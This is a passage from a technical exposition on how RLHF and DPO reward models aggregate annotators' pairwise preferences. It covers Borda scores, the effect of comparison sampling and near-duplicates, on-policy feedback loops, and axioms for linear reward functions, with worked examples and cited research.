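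In the earlier group, three annotators rank the responses $x, y, z$ and two rank them $y, z, x$. Everyone prefers $y$ to $z$, but only three of the five prefer $x$ to $z$, so comparisons with $z$ help $y$ more than $x$. The highest reward goes to $x$ if $z$ makes up less than a fifth of the comparison responses and to $y$ if it makes up more, even though nobody ranks $z$ first.

Majority cycles give the developer even more freedom. In the cycle from example two, $p$ beats $r$, $r$ beats $q$ and $q$ beats $p$, and the three tie if they appear equally often. If $r$ makes up half of the comparison responses and the others a quarter each, $p$ comes first. The Borda scores are 0.542 for $p$, 0.500 for $r$ and 0.458 for $q$, giving each response an even chance against itself. Oversampling a response favours the one that beats it, so oversampling $q$ instead puts $r$ first, and oversampling $p$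 puts $q$ first.

With the extra weight on $r$, the fitted Bradley-Terry reward of $p$ is about 0.17 above that of $r$ and 0.34 above that of $q$. The reward model then predicts that 58% of annotators prefer $p$ to $q$, although only a third do.

### Which responses can win?

A theorem from game theory tells us exactly which responses a developer could bring to the top by choosing $D$. Take a finite list of responses and a candidate $y$ from it. For $y$ to come first, perhaps jointly, no other response may have a higher Borda score. Imagine a game in which one player picks a lottery $q$ over the responses and the other picks $D$. The first player wants to make this payoff large, and the second wants to make it small:

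$$V(q,D)=\sum_{x}\sum_{z} q(x)\,D(z)\,\big[P(x\succ z)-P(y\succ z)\big].$$

The payoff is the average amount by which the lottery outscores $y$. A distribution $D$ puts $y$ first exactly when no lottery achieves a positive payoff against it, so a suitable $D$ exists exactly when $\min_D\max_q V\le 0$. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem,

$$\min_D\max_q V(q,D)=\max_q\min_D V(q,D).$$

On the right side, the second player sees the lottery before choosing $D$ and can put all the weight on whichever opponent suits $y$ best. The right side is therefore positive only if some lottery does better than $y$ against every opponent. So, up to ties, some comparison distribution makes $y$ optimal exactly when no lottery over responses does strictly better than $y$ against every opponent. If $D$ has to include every response, there must also be no lottery that does at least as well as $y$ against every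 opponent and strictly better against at least one.

In the group of five, $z$ fails the test, so no choice of comparisons can put it first. It gets 40% of the votes against $x$, none against $y$ and 50% against itself, while $x$ does better against all three, with 50%, 60% and 60%.

A Condorcet winner always passes, because no other response gets half the votes against it. If nearly all the comparison responses are the Condorcet winner, it ranks first. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove this in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, along with a similar result for preferences without a Condorcet winner. They consider suitable sampling realistic, since well-trained models tend to write better responses more often. But they prove that no fixed distribution of comparison responses works for all preferences, so a developer would need to know roughly what annotators want before deciding what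 to show them.

The choice of $D$ can also place a majority favourite far down the learned ranking. Chen and colleagues construct preferences with a consistent majority ranking for which the best response can rank anywhere except last, depending on $D$. It cannot rank last because it is a Condorcet winner, and a Condorcet winner always scores above average.

Very unpopular responses can pass the test too. In example one, six of the seven annotators prefer the response at 10 to the one at 20. But all seven prefer 20 to a response slightly above it, so no response can do better than 20 in that comparison. If more than two-thirds of the comparison responses are spread evenly between 20 and 22, and the rest evenly between −20 and 40, the reward peaks at 20, the favourite of the most cautious annotator. This could happen if a developer starts with a language model whose answers are mostly a little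 more cautious than anyone wants.

### Independent pairs and sequences of votes

McKelvey's voting sequences can reach responses that everyone likes less than the starting point. A reward model cannot rank such a response first if its reward function is unrestricted, every response has a positive chance of appearing, and the two responses in each pair are independent draws from $D$. If everyone prefers $x$ to $y$, then anyone who prefers $y$ to a third response $z$ also prefers $x$ to $z$. So $x$ does at least as well as $y$ against every other response, and strictly better against $x$ and $y$ themselves, which gives $x$ a higher Borda score.

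The independence of the draws matters. The sequence of four votes in example two began at (1,1) and ended at (4.5, 6.4), which all three annotators like less than (1,1). Suppose a developer trains a reward model on those four pairs alone. Each new response won by two votes to one, so the loss is lowest when each response's reward is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, higher than the previous one's. The next table compares these rewards with the votes each response wins if annotators compare all ten pairs.

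| Response | Reward from the four votes | Votes won over all ten pairs, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 9 |
| (2.1, 2.5) | 0.69 | 8 |
| (−2, 2.5) | 1.39 | 6 |
| (−2, −2.4) | 2.08 | 4 |
| (4.5, 6.4) | 2.77 | 3 |

The two rankings are exact opposites. The reward model trained on the four votes fits them perfectly, but it predicts that 94% of annotators prefer the last response to the first, when none do. A few comparisons between the other pairs would barely change this, because the loss weights each pair by how often it appears. Developers could collect data like this if they tested each new response only against the current favourite.

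Pair frequencies matter in another way when the language model can represent only some of the possible distributions over responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses in which DPO learns either the desired reward or its opposite, depending on how often each pair appears. DPO can learn the opposite reward even when the data cover every response.

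### When the comparisons make no difference

Chen and colleagues show that the DPO solution stays the same under every full-support comparison distribution only if a single Bradley-Terry model fits the annotators' preferences exactly. They prove this by considering distributions that put almost all their weight on two responses, where the fit must reproduce the true vote share for that pair. If the solution never changes, it must reproduce the true share for every pair, so one Bradley-Terry model fits all the preferences. The result also covers RLHF with a separate reward model, which *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) confirms has the same optimum as DPO if the penalties match.

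A weaker condition is enough to keep the ranking fixed. Suppose a majority ranking exists and, for any three responses in that order, the first beats the third by at least as much as it beats the second, and by at least as much as the second beats the third. Chen and colleagues call such preferences strongly transitive. Each response then does at least as well against every opponent as any lower-ranked response does, so no choice of comparisons can reverse the order of the two.

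The seven annotators in example one do not meet this condition, even though a majority winner exists. Six prefer 10 over 20, but only four prefer 0 over 20, and two are indifferent. This difference is why trimming the range could move the peak.

Shirali and colleagues give an example with noisy annotators. Half the annotators give the responses $y_1, y_2, y_3$ rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. Each annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model, but the group as a whole doesn't. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ appear equally often, raising the share of $y_3$ from 2% to 4% moves $y_1$ ahead of $y_2$. This small change is enough because annotators are almost evenly divided between $y_1$ and $y_2$, with 49.8% preferring $y_1$, and $y_1$ does noticeably better against $y_3$ than $y_2$ does.

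They also analysed a Pew survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for the four possible answers among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. Shifting a fifth of the comparison probability away from an even spread changed which answer had the highest Borda score. The survey didn't ask people to judge model responses, and the rewards are estimates, but the result suggests that the effect doesn't require specially constructed preferences.

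Much of the research on choosing which pairs to compare is about efficiency. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, assume that everyone's choices follow one Bradley-Terry reward. The number of comparisons needed to reduce the error to $\varepsilon$ grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for a learner that keeps sampling from its own latest version, but may grow like $1/\varepsilon^2$ for one that samples only from the initial model. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) compares schemes for choosing pairs and recommends Swiss InfoGain when the annotation budget is small. Better sampling leads to the same answer sooner when annotators share a reward, but it may lead to a different answer when they don't.

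### Near-duplicates

Giving $r$ half of the weight in the cycle has the same effect as adding one exact copy of it to an equally sampled list. Language models are likely to produce such copies. Halpern and colleagues explain that the models' responses tend to cluster around a few answers worded in many ways, so the number of versions of an answer may depend on the sampling process as much as on anyone's preferences.

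Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit is sensitive to near-duplicate responses. In their example, 40% of annotators rank three responses $a, b, c$, 30% rank them $c, a, b$ and 30% rank them $b, c, a$, with some noise in their choices. The Borda scores are 0.53 for $a$, 0.50 for $b$ and 0.47 for $c$. Adding a copy of $c$ changes them to 0.51, 0.54 and 0.48, so $b$ overtakes $a$. The copy helps $b$ because 64% of annotators prefer $b$ to $c$, while only 45% prefer $a$ to $c$.

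Developers can merge exact copies before training, but there is no natural cut-off for what counts as a near-copy. Procaccia and colleagues instead weight each response by the share of the response space that lies closer to it than to any other sampled response. In their example, the space is a unit square with responses at (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), whose weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last response at (0.9, 1) reduces the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, only slightly more than the original's 0.375. They then multiply each comparison's term in the Bradley-Terry loss by the weights of both responses. They prove that, if annotators' rewards vary smoothly over the space, adding a sufficiently close copy changes the rewards fitted with this weighted loss by an arbitrarily small amount.

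Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". An OpenAI model wrote the answers and simulated three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, adding near-duplicates moved the highest average reward from romance to art. With the weighted loss, the averages hardly changed. As they acknowledge, the answers and annotators were synthetic, so the experiment cannot show how often near-duplicates cause problems in practice.

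Halpern and colleagues stress that the remedy's weights depend on how one represents responses as points, how one measures distance and which region counts as the response space. In the cycle in example two, changing the region changes which comes first. If the region is the triangle ABC, the weights are 0.31 for $p$, 0.42 for $q$ and 0.27 for $r$, and $r$ comes first. If it is a very large circle, they are 0.33, 0.30 and 0.36, and $p$ comes first. The weighted loss approximates even sampling over the chosen region, so it protects against accidental crowding, but someone still has to choose the region.

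### When the model supplies the comparisons

Developers often train on on-policy data, which *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines as pairs written by the model in training or a recent version of it. Some methods collect new judgements throughout training. A cheaper approach is to generate a batch of responses in advance and mix it with older data. In both cases, the language model's own responses help determine what it is trained on next.

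Chen and colleagues study this feedback using identity preference optimisation, which maximises the Borda score directly, minus the usual penalty for drifting. Let $\pi_t$ be the language model in round $t$. It supplies a share $\lambda$ of the comparison responses, and a fixed distribution $D_0$ supplies the rest. The next version is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto \pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\,e^{\beta\,\text{Borda}_t(y)},\qquad D_t=\lambda\pi_t+(1-\lambda)D_0,$$

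where $\text{Borda}_t$ is the Borda score under $D_t$. The setting $\alpha$ controls what the penalty ties the model to. At $\alpha=0$ it is always the original model, and at $\alpha=1$ it is the version from the round before.

In the cycle among $p$, $q$ and $r$, suppose that the model produces $r$ slightly too often. This raises the score of $p$, which beats $r$. As $p$ becomes more common, it raises the score of $q$, and $q$ then does the same for $r$. If $\pi_{\text{base}}$ and $D_0$ are even, an equal mixture of the three responses is a resting point, but Chen and colleagues show that the model never settles there when

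$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\beta^2\lambda^2}{3}>1.$$

Here $a$ is the amount by which each majority exceeds one half, which is 1/6 in this example. If all comparisons are on-policy, the threshold is $\beta\approx 10.4$ for $\alpha=0$ and about 4.5 for $\alpha=0.9$. If $\alpha=1$, the mixture is always unstable. Beyond the threshold, the response the model is most likely to give depends on when the developer stops training. Using more data from a fixed source or tying the model to a fixed version makes the process more stable, and Chen and colleagues prove that it converges for any preferences if these measures are strong enough.

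When preferences are strongly transitive, the choice of comparisons doesn't change the ranking, but if each version of the model is kept close only to the previous one, the model eventually collapses to producing the top response every time. A fixed reference prevents complete collapse, although the model can still come arbitrarily close to it as $\beta\lambda/(1-\alpha)$ grows.

Chen and colleagues simulated both cases with preferences derived from HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset in which people rated responses on several attributes. For each pair of responses, they chose one attribute at random and converted the difference in ratings on it into a vote share. A higher $\alpha$ or $\beta\lambda$ strengthened the oscillations on average across 118 cyclic cases and reduced variety across 4,924 strongly transitive ones. These simulations confirm the mathematics in a wider range of cases than the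 proofs cover. But the cycles came from choosing attributes at random, and the simulations did not involve training a language model, so they do not show how often real training would oscillate.

### Small steps and the geometric median

On-policy responses may also be very similar to one another. Suppose that they are spread evenly over a small ball around the model's current output $y$. Write each one as $y+\varepsilon a$, where $\varepsilon$ is the radius of the ball and $a$ is a vector of length at most 1. For an annotator whose ideal point is $v_i$,

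$$\lVert y+\varepsilon a-v_i\rVert\approx\lVert y-v_i\rVert-\varepsilon\,a\cdot u_i,\qquad u_i=\frac{v_i-y}{\lVert v_i-y\rVert}.$$

The vector $u_i$ has length 1 and points from the current output towards the annotator's ideal point. The annotator prefers whichever response lies further in that direction, and it makes no difference how far away the ideal point is. With $N$ annotators, the Borda score is therefore approximately

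$$\text{Borda}(y+\varepsilon a)\approx\frac1N\sum_i F(a\cdot u_i),$$

where $F(t)$ is the share of responses that lie less than $\varepsilon t$ from $y$ in a given direction. This share is the same for every direction because the ball is round.

A small training step makes responses with high Borda scores more likely, which moves the average output along the average of $a\,\text{Borda}(y+\varepsilon a)$. By symmetry, each annotator's term in this average points along $u_i$, and all the terms have the same length. The output therefore moves along $\sum_i u_i$, the direction in which the total distance $\sum_i\lVert y-v_i\rVert$ falls fastest. With small enough steps, repeated training moves the output towards the geometric median, the point where the total distance is smallest.

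In example two, the geometric median is about (0.70, 0.75), from which the three ideal points lie in directions 120° apart. Sampling evenly over the whole plane put the peak at (1.33, 1.00). The calculation is exact for identity preference optimisation in the limit of small steps. Bradley-Terry rewards have the same order as Borda scores but are not proportional to them, so the path can differ. With three annotators, however, the resting point is the same because the three directions are symmetric.

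Narrow sampling also removes the dependence on the number of dimensions. In example one, the geometric median is 0 however many dimensions the responses vary along, whereas the peak under even sampling moved from 0 almost to 10 as dimensions were added. If there is a majority winner, it is a geometric median, because the pulls from opposite sides cancel there. In the group of five, moving one annotator out to (60,0) shifts the mean to (10,0) but leaves the geometric median at (0,0).

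All of this assumes that annotators can reliably tell very similar responses apart. If they choose noisily according to quadratic utilities, as in the previous section, every choice within a small enough ball is close to a coin flip. The strong-noise approximation then applies even if annotators are consistent on larger differences, and training leads to the mean instead. If utility falls in proportion to distance, training on these noisy choices leads back to the geometric median.

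Garg, Kamble and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces*, study a similar process with human voters. Each voter in turn moves the current proposal to their favourite point within a small ball around it, and the ball shrinks over time. They prove that if each voter's utility falls in proportion to the Euclidean distance from their ideal point, the proposal converges to the point with the smallest average distance to the voters' ideal points.

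They then had more than 2,000 online workers adjust the US federal budget in this way. When they limited the straight-line distance of each move, as the theorem requires for these preferences, the process led to several different final budgets. It converged consistently only when they limited the change to each budget item separately. Garg and colleagues take this as evidence that people judged the items largely independently. If so, the process leads these voters to the median on each item rather than to the geometric median.

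## What changes when the reward can depend only on certain features?

The Borda theorem assumes that each response's reward can be set independently. A real reward model computes rewards from parameters that all responses share. Changing a parameter to correct one response's reward therefore changes the rewards of other responses.

The simplest version describes each response by a fixed list of $d$ numbers, its feature vector $\phi(y)$, and learns one weight per feature:

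$$r_\theta(y) = \theta\cdot\phi(y).$$

Halpern and colleagues explain that a developer gets a reward model of this kind by training only the output layer of a language model. The rest of the model supplies the features and stays fixed. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study voting rules whose output must take this form, a subject they call linear social choice. In their model, each annotator also ranks responses by a weighted sum of the features, so annotators differ only in their weights.

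### What the shared weights can match

With free rewards, the Bradley-Terry fit matches every response's overall win rate. With shared weights, the chain rule multiplies each response's term by its feature vector and adds the terms up. At the minimum,

$$\sum_y D(y)\,\big[\text{Predicted}(y)-\text{Borda}(y)\big]\,\phi(y) = 0,$$

where $\text{Predicted}(y)$ is the win rate that the model predicts for $y$. The brackets no longer have to be zero one by one. Only $d$ weighted sums of them do, one per feature. If the model underestimates one response and overestimates another with nearly the same features, the two errors cancel.

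*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the same fit in terms of pairs. It proves that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actual and predicted vote shares, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compare it. The fitted reward is therefore the one, among those the features allow, whose predicted vote shares are closest to the actual ones by this weighted average.

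### How a unanimous preference can lose

Ge and colleagues test such rewards against two requirements. Unanimity requires that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. Majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences form a ranking that some choice of weights can produce, the learned reward produces the same ranking. They prove that a reward learned with the Bradley-Terry loss can violate both, even if every annotator supplies a complete ranking. The same is true of any other loss $\ell$ that falls below $\ell(0)$ somewhere and is either convex and nondecreasing or strictly convex, which covers most losses in common use.

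A simplified version of their construction has four responses and two features, detail and warmth. Two annotators value a response at its detail plus twice its warmth, so they rank the responses $a, b', b, c$. A third wants as little detail as possible and ignores warmth, so their ranking is $c, b', b, a$. The three annotators agree only that $b'$ is better than $b$. The first two prefer $b'$ because it is slightly warmer, and the third prefers it because it is slightly less detailed.

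If annotators compare all six pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest with a weight of 0.487 on detail and 0.071 on warmth.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Actual win rate | Predicted win rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 2 | 1 | 67% | 66% | 1.045 |
| $b$ | 1 | 1 | 33% | 51% | 0.558 |
| $b'$ | 0.98 | 1.02 | 67% | 50% | 0.550 |
| $c$ | 0 | 0 | 33% | 33% | 0 |

The reward model ranks $b$ above $b'$, although all three annotators prefer $b'$. Its errors on these two responses are large, but they cancel because they have opposite signs and the responses have almost identical features.

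In the other five comparisons, two annotators out of three favour the more detailed response. A moderate weight on detail alone fits those votes fairly well, but it scores $b'$ slightly below $b$. Because $b$ and $b'$ differ by only 0.02 on each feature, the weight on warmth would have to exceed the weight on detail by about 20 to predict that even 60% of annotators prefer $b'$. At least one of the predictions for those five comparisons would then be close to certain, although the annotators split two to one, and this overconfidence would greatly increase the loss.

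Weights of 1 and 2 give the correct ranking, $a, b', b, c$, which matches the majority's preference on every pair. The fit could have produced this ranking but did not, so it violates majority consistency as well as unanimity.

The original proof uses six responses: $a$, $b$, $c$ and a near-copy of each. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) point out in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that one near-copy is enough. They compare the effect to a limited budget. Disagreement along some directions in feature space keeps the weights small, and comparisons that are frequent or involve large feature differences have the most influence on how that limited weight is divided among the features.

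### Majority labels fix only part of the problem

Ge and colleagues prove that training on the majority's choice for each pair restores majority consistency if the loss is nondecreasing and falls below $\ell(0)$ somewhere. In the example, this would put $b'$ back above $b$. But they also prove that when the output must be linear in the features, every rule that uses only the direction of each majority violates unanimity for some groups of annotators.

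Ge and colleagues' proof uses majority preferences that form a ranking no choice of weights can produce. Any ranking the rule outputs must therefore reverse at least one majority preference, and the rule's input doesn't include the size of that majority. Whichever linear ranking the rule picks, some group of annotators with the same majority preferences unanimously opposes one of the reversals. Without the restriction to linear rewards, the Copeland ranking never reverses a unanimous preference.

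Ge and colleagues therefore propose a rule that also uses information about which preferences are unanimous. The rule fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that some set of weights can put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the highest Copeland score. This satisfies both requirements if each annotator's own ranking is linear in the features.

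### A linear reward has no peak inside the space

Suppose the features are a response's coordinates in the spatial model. Moving a distance $t$ in the direction of the weight vector $\theta$ raises the reward by $t\lVert\theta\rVert$ from any starting point. The response with the highest reward therefore lies on the edge of the feasible region, unless all the weights are zero.

This can go badly in example one if the comparison responses are spread evenly over the caution scale from −20 to 40. The reward is $\theta x$, so it is highest at one end of the scale. The four annotators at 0 usually choose the less cautious of two responses, because 0 is below the middle of the range, which is 10. The one at 20 leans equally strongly the other way, and the two at 10 lean neither way. The fitted $\theta$ is therefore negative and the reward peaks at −20, although all seven annotators prefer 0 to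 −20.

Even if all seven annotators shared an ideal point of 11, just above the middle of the range, the reward would peak at 40. If they shared an ideal point of 10, $\theta$ would be zero and every response would get the same reward.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the damage, but it does not give annotators what they want. If the starting model's caution is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, the optimal trained model has the same variance and mean $\mu+\beta\theta s^2$, so how far the model moves depends on $\beta$ as much as on anyone's preferences.

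Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, find the same geometry in a more general setting. They summarise a model by its average effect on each feature over the choices it makes in use. For a finite set of choices, the possible effects form a convex polytope. Each person's linear utility is highest at a corner, and so is the average across people. So if utility is linear in the raw coordinates, nobody wants anything moderate. But Wojtowicz and colleagues stress that utility only has to be linear in the chosen features, and that one can add features.

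### Adding squared length

For Euclidean preferences, one extra feature is enough. Give the squared length $\lVert y\rVert^2$ a weight of $-c$. If $c$ is positive,

$$w\cdot y - c\lVert y\rVert^2 = -c\,\Big\lVert y-\frac{w}{2c}\Big\rVert^2 + \frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{4c},$$

which peaks at $w/2c$ and falls off equally in every direction. If $c$ is zero or negative, the optimum is back at the edge. An annotator with ideal point $v$ and quadratic utility also fits this form, because

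$$-\lVert y-v\rVert^2 = 2v\cdot y-\lVert y\rVert^2-\lVert v\rVert^2.$$

An annotator with ideal point $v$ has weights $2v$ on the coordinates and $-1$ on squared length. Averaging these weights across annotators gives a reward that peaks at the mean of the ideal points, as it does for noisy choices in the strong-noise limit.

With this feature and a positive $c$, the reward respects every unanimous preference exactly when its peak is in the Pareto set, which is the convex hull of people's ideal points. The reward ranks responses by how close they are to its peak. If everyone prefers $y$ to $y'$, all the ideal points are on $y$'s side of the hyperplane halfway between the two responses, and so is their convex hull. If the peak is in the hull, the reward therefore also ranks $y$ above $y'$. If the peak is outside the hull, some hyperplane separates the peak from the hull. When two responses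 are mirror images in that hyperplane, everyone prefers the one on the hull's side, but the reward ranks the other higher.

A reward that passes this test can still peak in a different place from a free reward. In example one, with noiseless choices and comparison responses from −20 to 40, a free reward peaks at 0, the median. The best-fitting reward of the form $wx-cx^2$ peaks at about 6.1, near the mean of 5.71. The free reward has a sharp corner at 0, where four annotators have their ideal point. A parabola cannot reproduce a corner, and its peak depends on the fit over the whole range. Four of the seven annotators prefer 0 to the parabola's peak.

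### Richer reward functions

Hollender and Kraiczy show that making a polynomial reward function more flexible by raising its degree does not guarantee that it respects unanimity. For any fixed degree $k$, they construct a set of $k(k+1)+2$ responses in a plane for which the best fit violates both unanimity and majority consistency. The set has 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The result covers losses that are strictly convex, bounded below and increasing at zero, including the Bradley-Terry loss.

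The construction has two annotators who want more of the first feature and one who wants more of the second. Among most of the responses, each gain on the first feature comes with a larger loss on the second. The best-fitting rewards follow the majority and rise with the first feature, but because of this pattern they also equal minus the sum of the two features. There are enough responses to rule out every other polynomial of degree $k$ or less. The last response is close to an existing one but slightly higher on both features, so all three annotators prefer it to that one even though it gets a lower reward.

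This could happen with ordinary data. If the more thorough answers in a dataset are also much less readable, a reward model can fit the choices of people who want thoroughness by penalising readability. It then underrates a new answer that is both more thorough and more readable.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity fails in a similar way for neural networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, a standard type of artificial neuron, if the width is fixed and the parameters stay within a suitable bound. They conjecture that this result extends to deeper networks and to fixed-size transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

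### Changing the comparisons instead

Hollender and Kraiczy also find conditions under which the best-fitting linear reward never reverses a unanimous preference. It is sufficient that the differences between the two feature vectors in each comparison have the same length and point in all directions equally often, and that at least two annotators have different directions of preference.

The proof relies on symmetry. For weights of a given size, an annotator's contribution to the loss depends only on the angle between the learned weights and the annotator's own, and it falls as the angle shrinks. Suppose the learned weights ranked some pair in the opposite order to every annotator. Turning them towards the direction that every annotator prefers, while keeping their size fixed, can shrink their angle with every annotator's weights. This lowers every annotator's contribution, so the original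 weights were not optimal.

Both conditions matter in general. Hollender and Kraiczy give a counterexample in which directions are uniform but lengths vary. A developer can easily equalise lengths by rescaling every difference before computing the loss. In the four-response example, rescaling alone puts $b'$ back above $b$, and the model predicts that 77% of annotators prefer $b'$ to $b$. But rescaling also puts $b'$ above $a$, although two of the three annotators prefer $a$.

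Majority consistency can fail even with uniform data, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable in this setting. If annotators form two camps, it requires the reward to follow the larger camp entirely, so the reward's weights jump from one camp's to the other's as support passes 50%. They consider unanimity more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, than when they are a large group of people, who will rarely agree on everything.

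### What finer features cost

Dong and colleagues examine how the choice of features affects the fit when the reward can be any function of those features, so that two responses with identical features must get the same reward. They average the vote shares over all response pairs that are indistinguishable by their features. The loss above the theoretical minimum is then exactly the sum of the embedding loss, which measures how far the actual vote shares are from these averages, and the agreement cost, which measures how far the averages are from the reward model's predictions.

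Their example is the earlier cycle with probabilities of 2/3, now with two yes-or-no features that distinguish the three responses. With both features, the embedding loss is zero and all of the excess loss is agreement cost. With only the first feature, two of the responses look identical, the averaged vote shares are all one half, and a constant reward fits them perfectly. If the three pairs are equally common, the total excess loss is 0.057 per comparison in both cases, so adding the second feature only moves that loss from embedding loss to agreement cost.

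Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds on the two parts, one of which rises while the other falls as the features become finer. In experiments with synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot answers, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. Any reward that is a function of the coarser features is also a function of the finer ones, so extra features cannot raise the lowest achievable loss on the same comparisons. An intermediate minimum must therefore come from limits on the rewards or from errors in fitting and estimation. Coarser features can also hide a cycle that finer ones would reveal, but people still disagree when the cycle is hidden.

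Dong and colleagues show that training the features and the reward together is not guaranteed to find the right balance. In their setup, each round of training makes high-reward responses more common, with no penalty for drifting from the original model. Neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles has to fall, and the process can settle only where all remaining responses have the same reward.

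### Counting violations directly

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. The method adds a correction $\varepsilon_y$ to each response's linear reward and requires the corrected rewards to respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible. If the majority preferences contain cycles, the method first drops enough of them to break the cycles. It then minimises the total size of the corrections plus a penalty for each comparison that the linear part gets wrong or gets right by too small a margin. The developer keeps only the linear part, because the corrections don't apply to new responses.

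Nasipuri and colleagues tested this on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes group statements for people to deliberate on. For each question, five people ranked four statements. The researchers sampled 500 questions at a time and described each statement by 768 features from a pretrained text model.

| Share of preferences reversed | Linear Bradley-Terry | Linear program |
|---|---|---|
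| Unanimous preferences | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Other majority preferences | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All of these | 17.51% | 1.39% |

The unanimous row is the fairer comparison. The linear program is designed to follow majorities, while the Bradley-Terry loss weighs all the votes, so part of the gap in the second row reflects their different objectives. In the first row, the standard fit reverses about one unanimous preference in 45. These rates are for the same comparisons that the methods were fitted to. Participants compared statements only within each question, which leaves at most 1,500 independent differences for 768 weights to fit, so the linear program could do well here and less well on new statements.

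### Networks that learn their features

Many developers train the whole network, so the features change along with the weights, and Halpern and colleagues therefore describe the linear model as a convenient special case. Part of the analysis still applies, because the network usually ends in a linear layer. If training converges without a penalty on the weights, the derivative of the loss with respect to that layer is zero, so the earlier equation holds for the learned features, summed over all prompts. Large errors on responses with similar features can still cancel, even if the responses are to different prompts.

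Training can change which responses have similar features. In the four-response example, a flexible network could lower its loss by learning a feature that separates $b'$ from $b$. Hollender and Kraiczy's theorems do not rule this out, because Hollender and Kraiczy fix the network's size first and then choose responses on which it fails. The theorems show that no fixed size in the classes they study guarantees unanimity, but not that violations are common. Separating two responses lowers a large network's loss most when annotators often compare them. If annotators rarely or never compare them, separating them lowers the loss very little, and the reward may not reflect even a unanimous preference.

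## How far is the result from the best response on average?

Even with unlimited data and a separate score for every response, a reward model can favour a response that serves people worse on average than another would. The usual benchmark is average utility,

$$\bar u(y) = \frac1N\sum_i u_i(y),$$

where $u_i(y)$ measures how much annotator $i$ values response $y$. Unlike majority rule, this benchmark depends on how strongly people feel, and pairwise choices carry only limited information about that.

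### The same choices with different averages

Suppose again that 60% of comparisons favour a blunt reply over a warm one. Each annotator now follows their own Bradley-Terry model, so the difference between the utilities they assign to the two replies determines how often they choose the blunt one. The table describes two populations that fit the data.

| Population | Share of annotators | Chance of choosing the blunt reply | Utility of blunt minus utility of warm |
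|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Two | 70% | 85.5% | 1.77 |
| Two | 30% | 0.5% | −5.29 |

In population two, the blunt reply wins 0.7 × 85.5% + 0.3 × 0.5% = 60% of comparisons, as in population one, so the fitted reward gap is 0.41 in both. The blunt reply's average utility is also 0.41 higher than the warm reply's in population one. But in population two it is 0.35 lower, so the warm reply is better on average there.

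This happens because the logistic function flattens out for large differences. If the minority's difference grew from −5.29 to −50, the blunt reply's share would fall only from 60% to 59.85%, while the average difference would fall to −13.8. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a similar example in which 70% of users gain 1 from an option and 30% lose $M$. The option wins at least 51% of comparisons however large $M$ is, so the fitted reward is higher for it even when the average loss is very large.

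Noiseless choices contain even less information. In example one, the seven annotators rank responses by distance whether their utility falls in proportion to the distance or to its square, so they make the same choices in both cases. But the best response on average is 0 in the first case and 5.71 in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

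There is one exception. Suppose that choice probabilities are exactly linear in utility differences, as they nearly are when annotators choose very noisily:

$$P_i(y\succ y') = \tfrac12 + k\,[u_i(y)-u_i(y')],$$

with $k$ small enough to keep every probability between 0 and 1. The response with the higher average utility then wins more than half of the comparisons. It also has the higher Borda score, whichever responses annotators compare. With $k = 0.09$, population two would choose the blunt reply only 46.9% of the time. Halpern and colleagues explain that for any non-linear link one can construct pairs of populations like those in the table.

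### When the Borda order is right

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which the Borda order matches the order by average utility. Each annotator's utility can be written as $u_i(y) = \bar u(y) + \varepsilon_i(y)$, where $\bar u(y)$ is the average utility and $\varepsilon_i(y)$ is the annotator's deviation from it. The two orders match if the deviations are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response, and if the difference between two deviations can be arbitrarily close to zero. The chance that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ is then the same increasing function of $\bar u(y)-\bar u(y')$ for every pair. A response with higher average utility therefore does better in comparisons with every other response, which gives it a higher Borda score.

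Independent errors of judgement might satisfy this condition, but differences in taste usually won't. In the spatial model, an annotator who likes a response more than most people do tends to like its neighbours more too, so the deviations are not independent.

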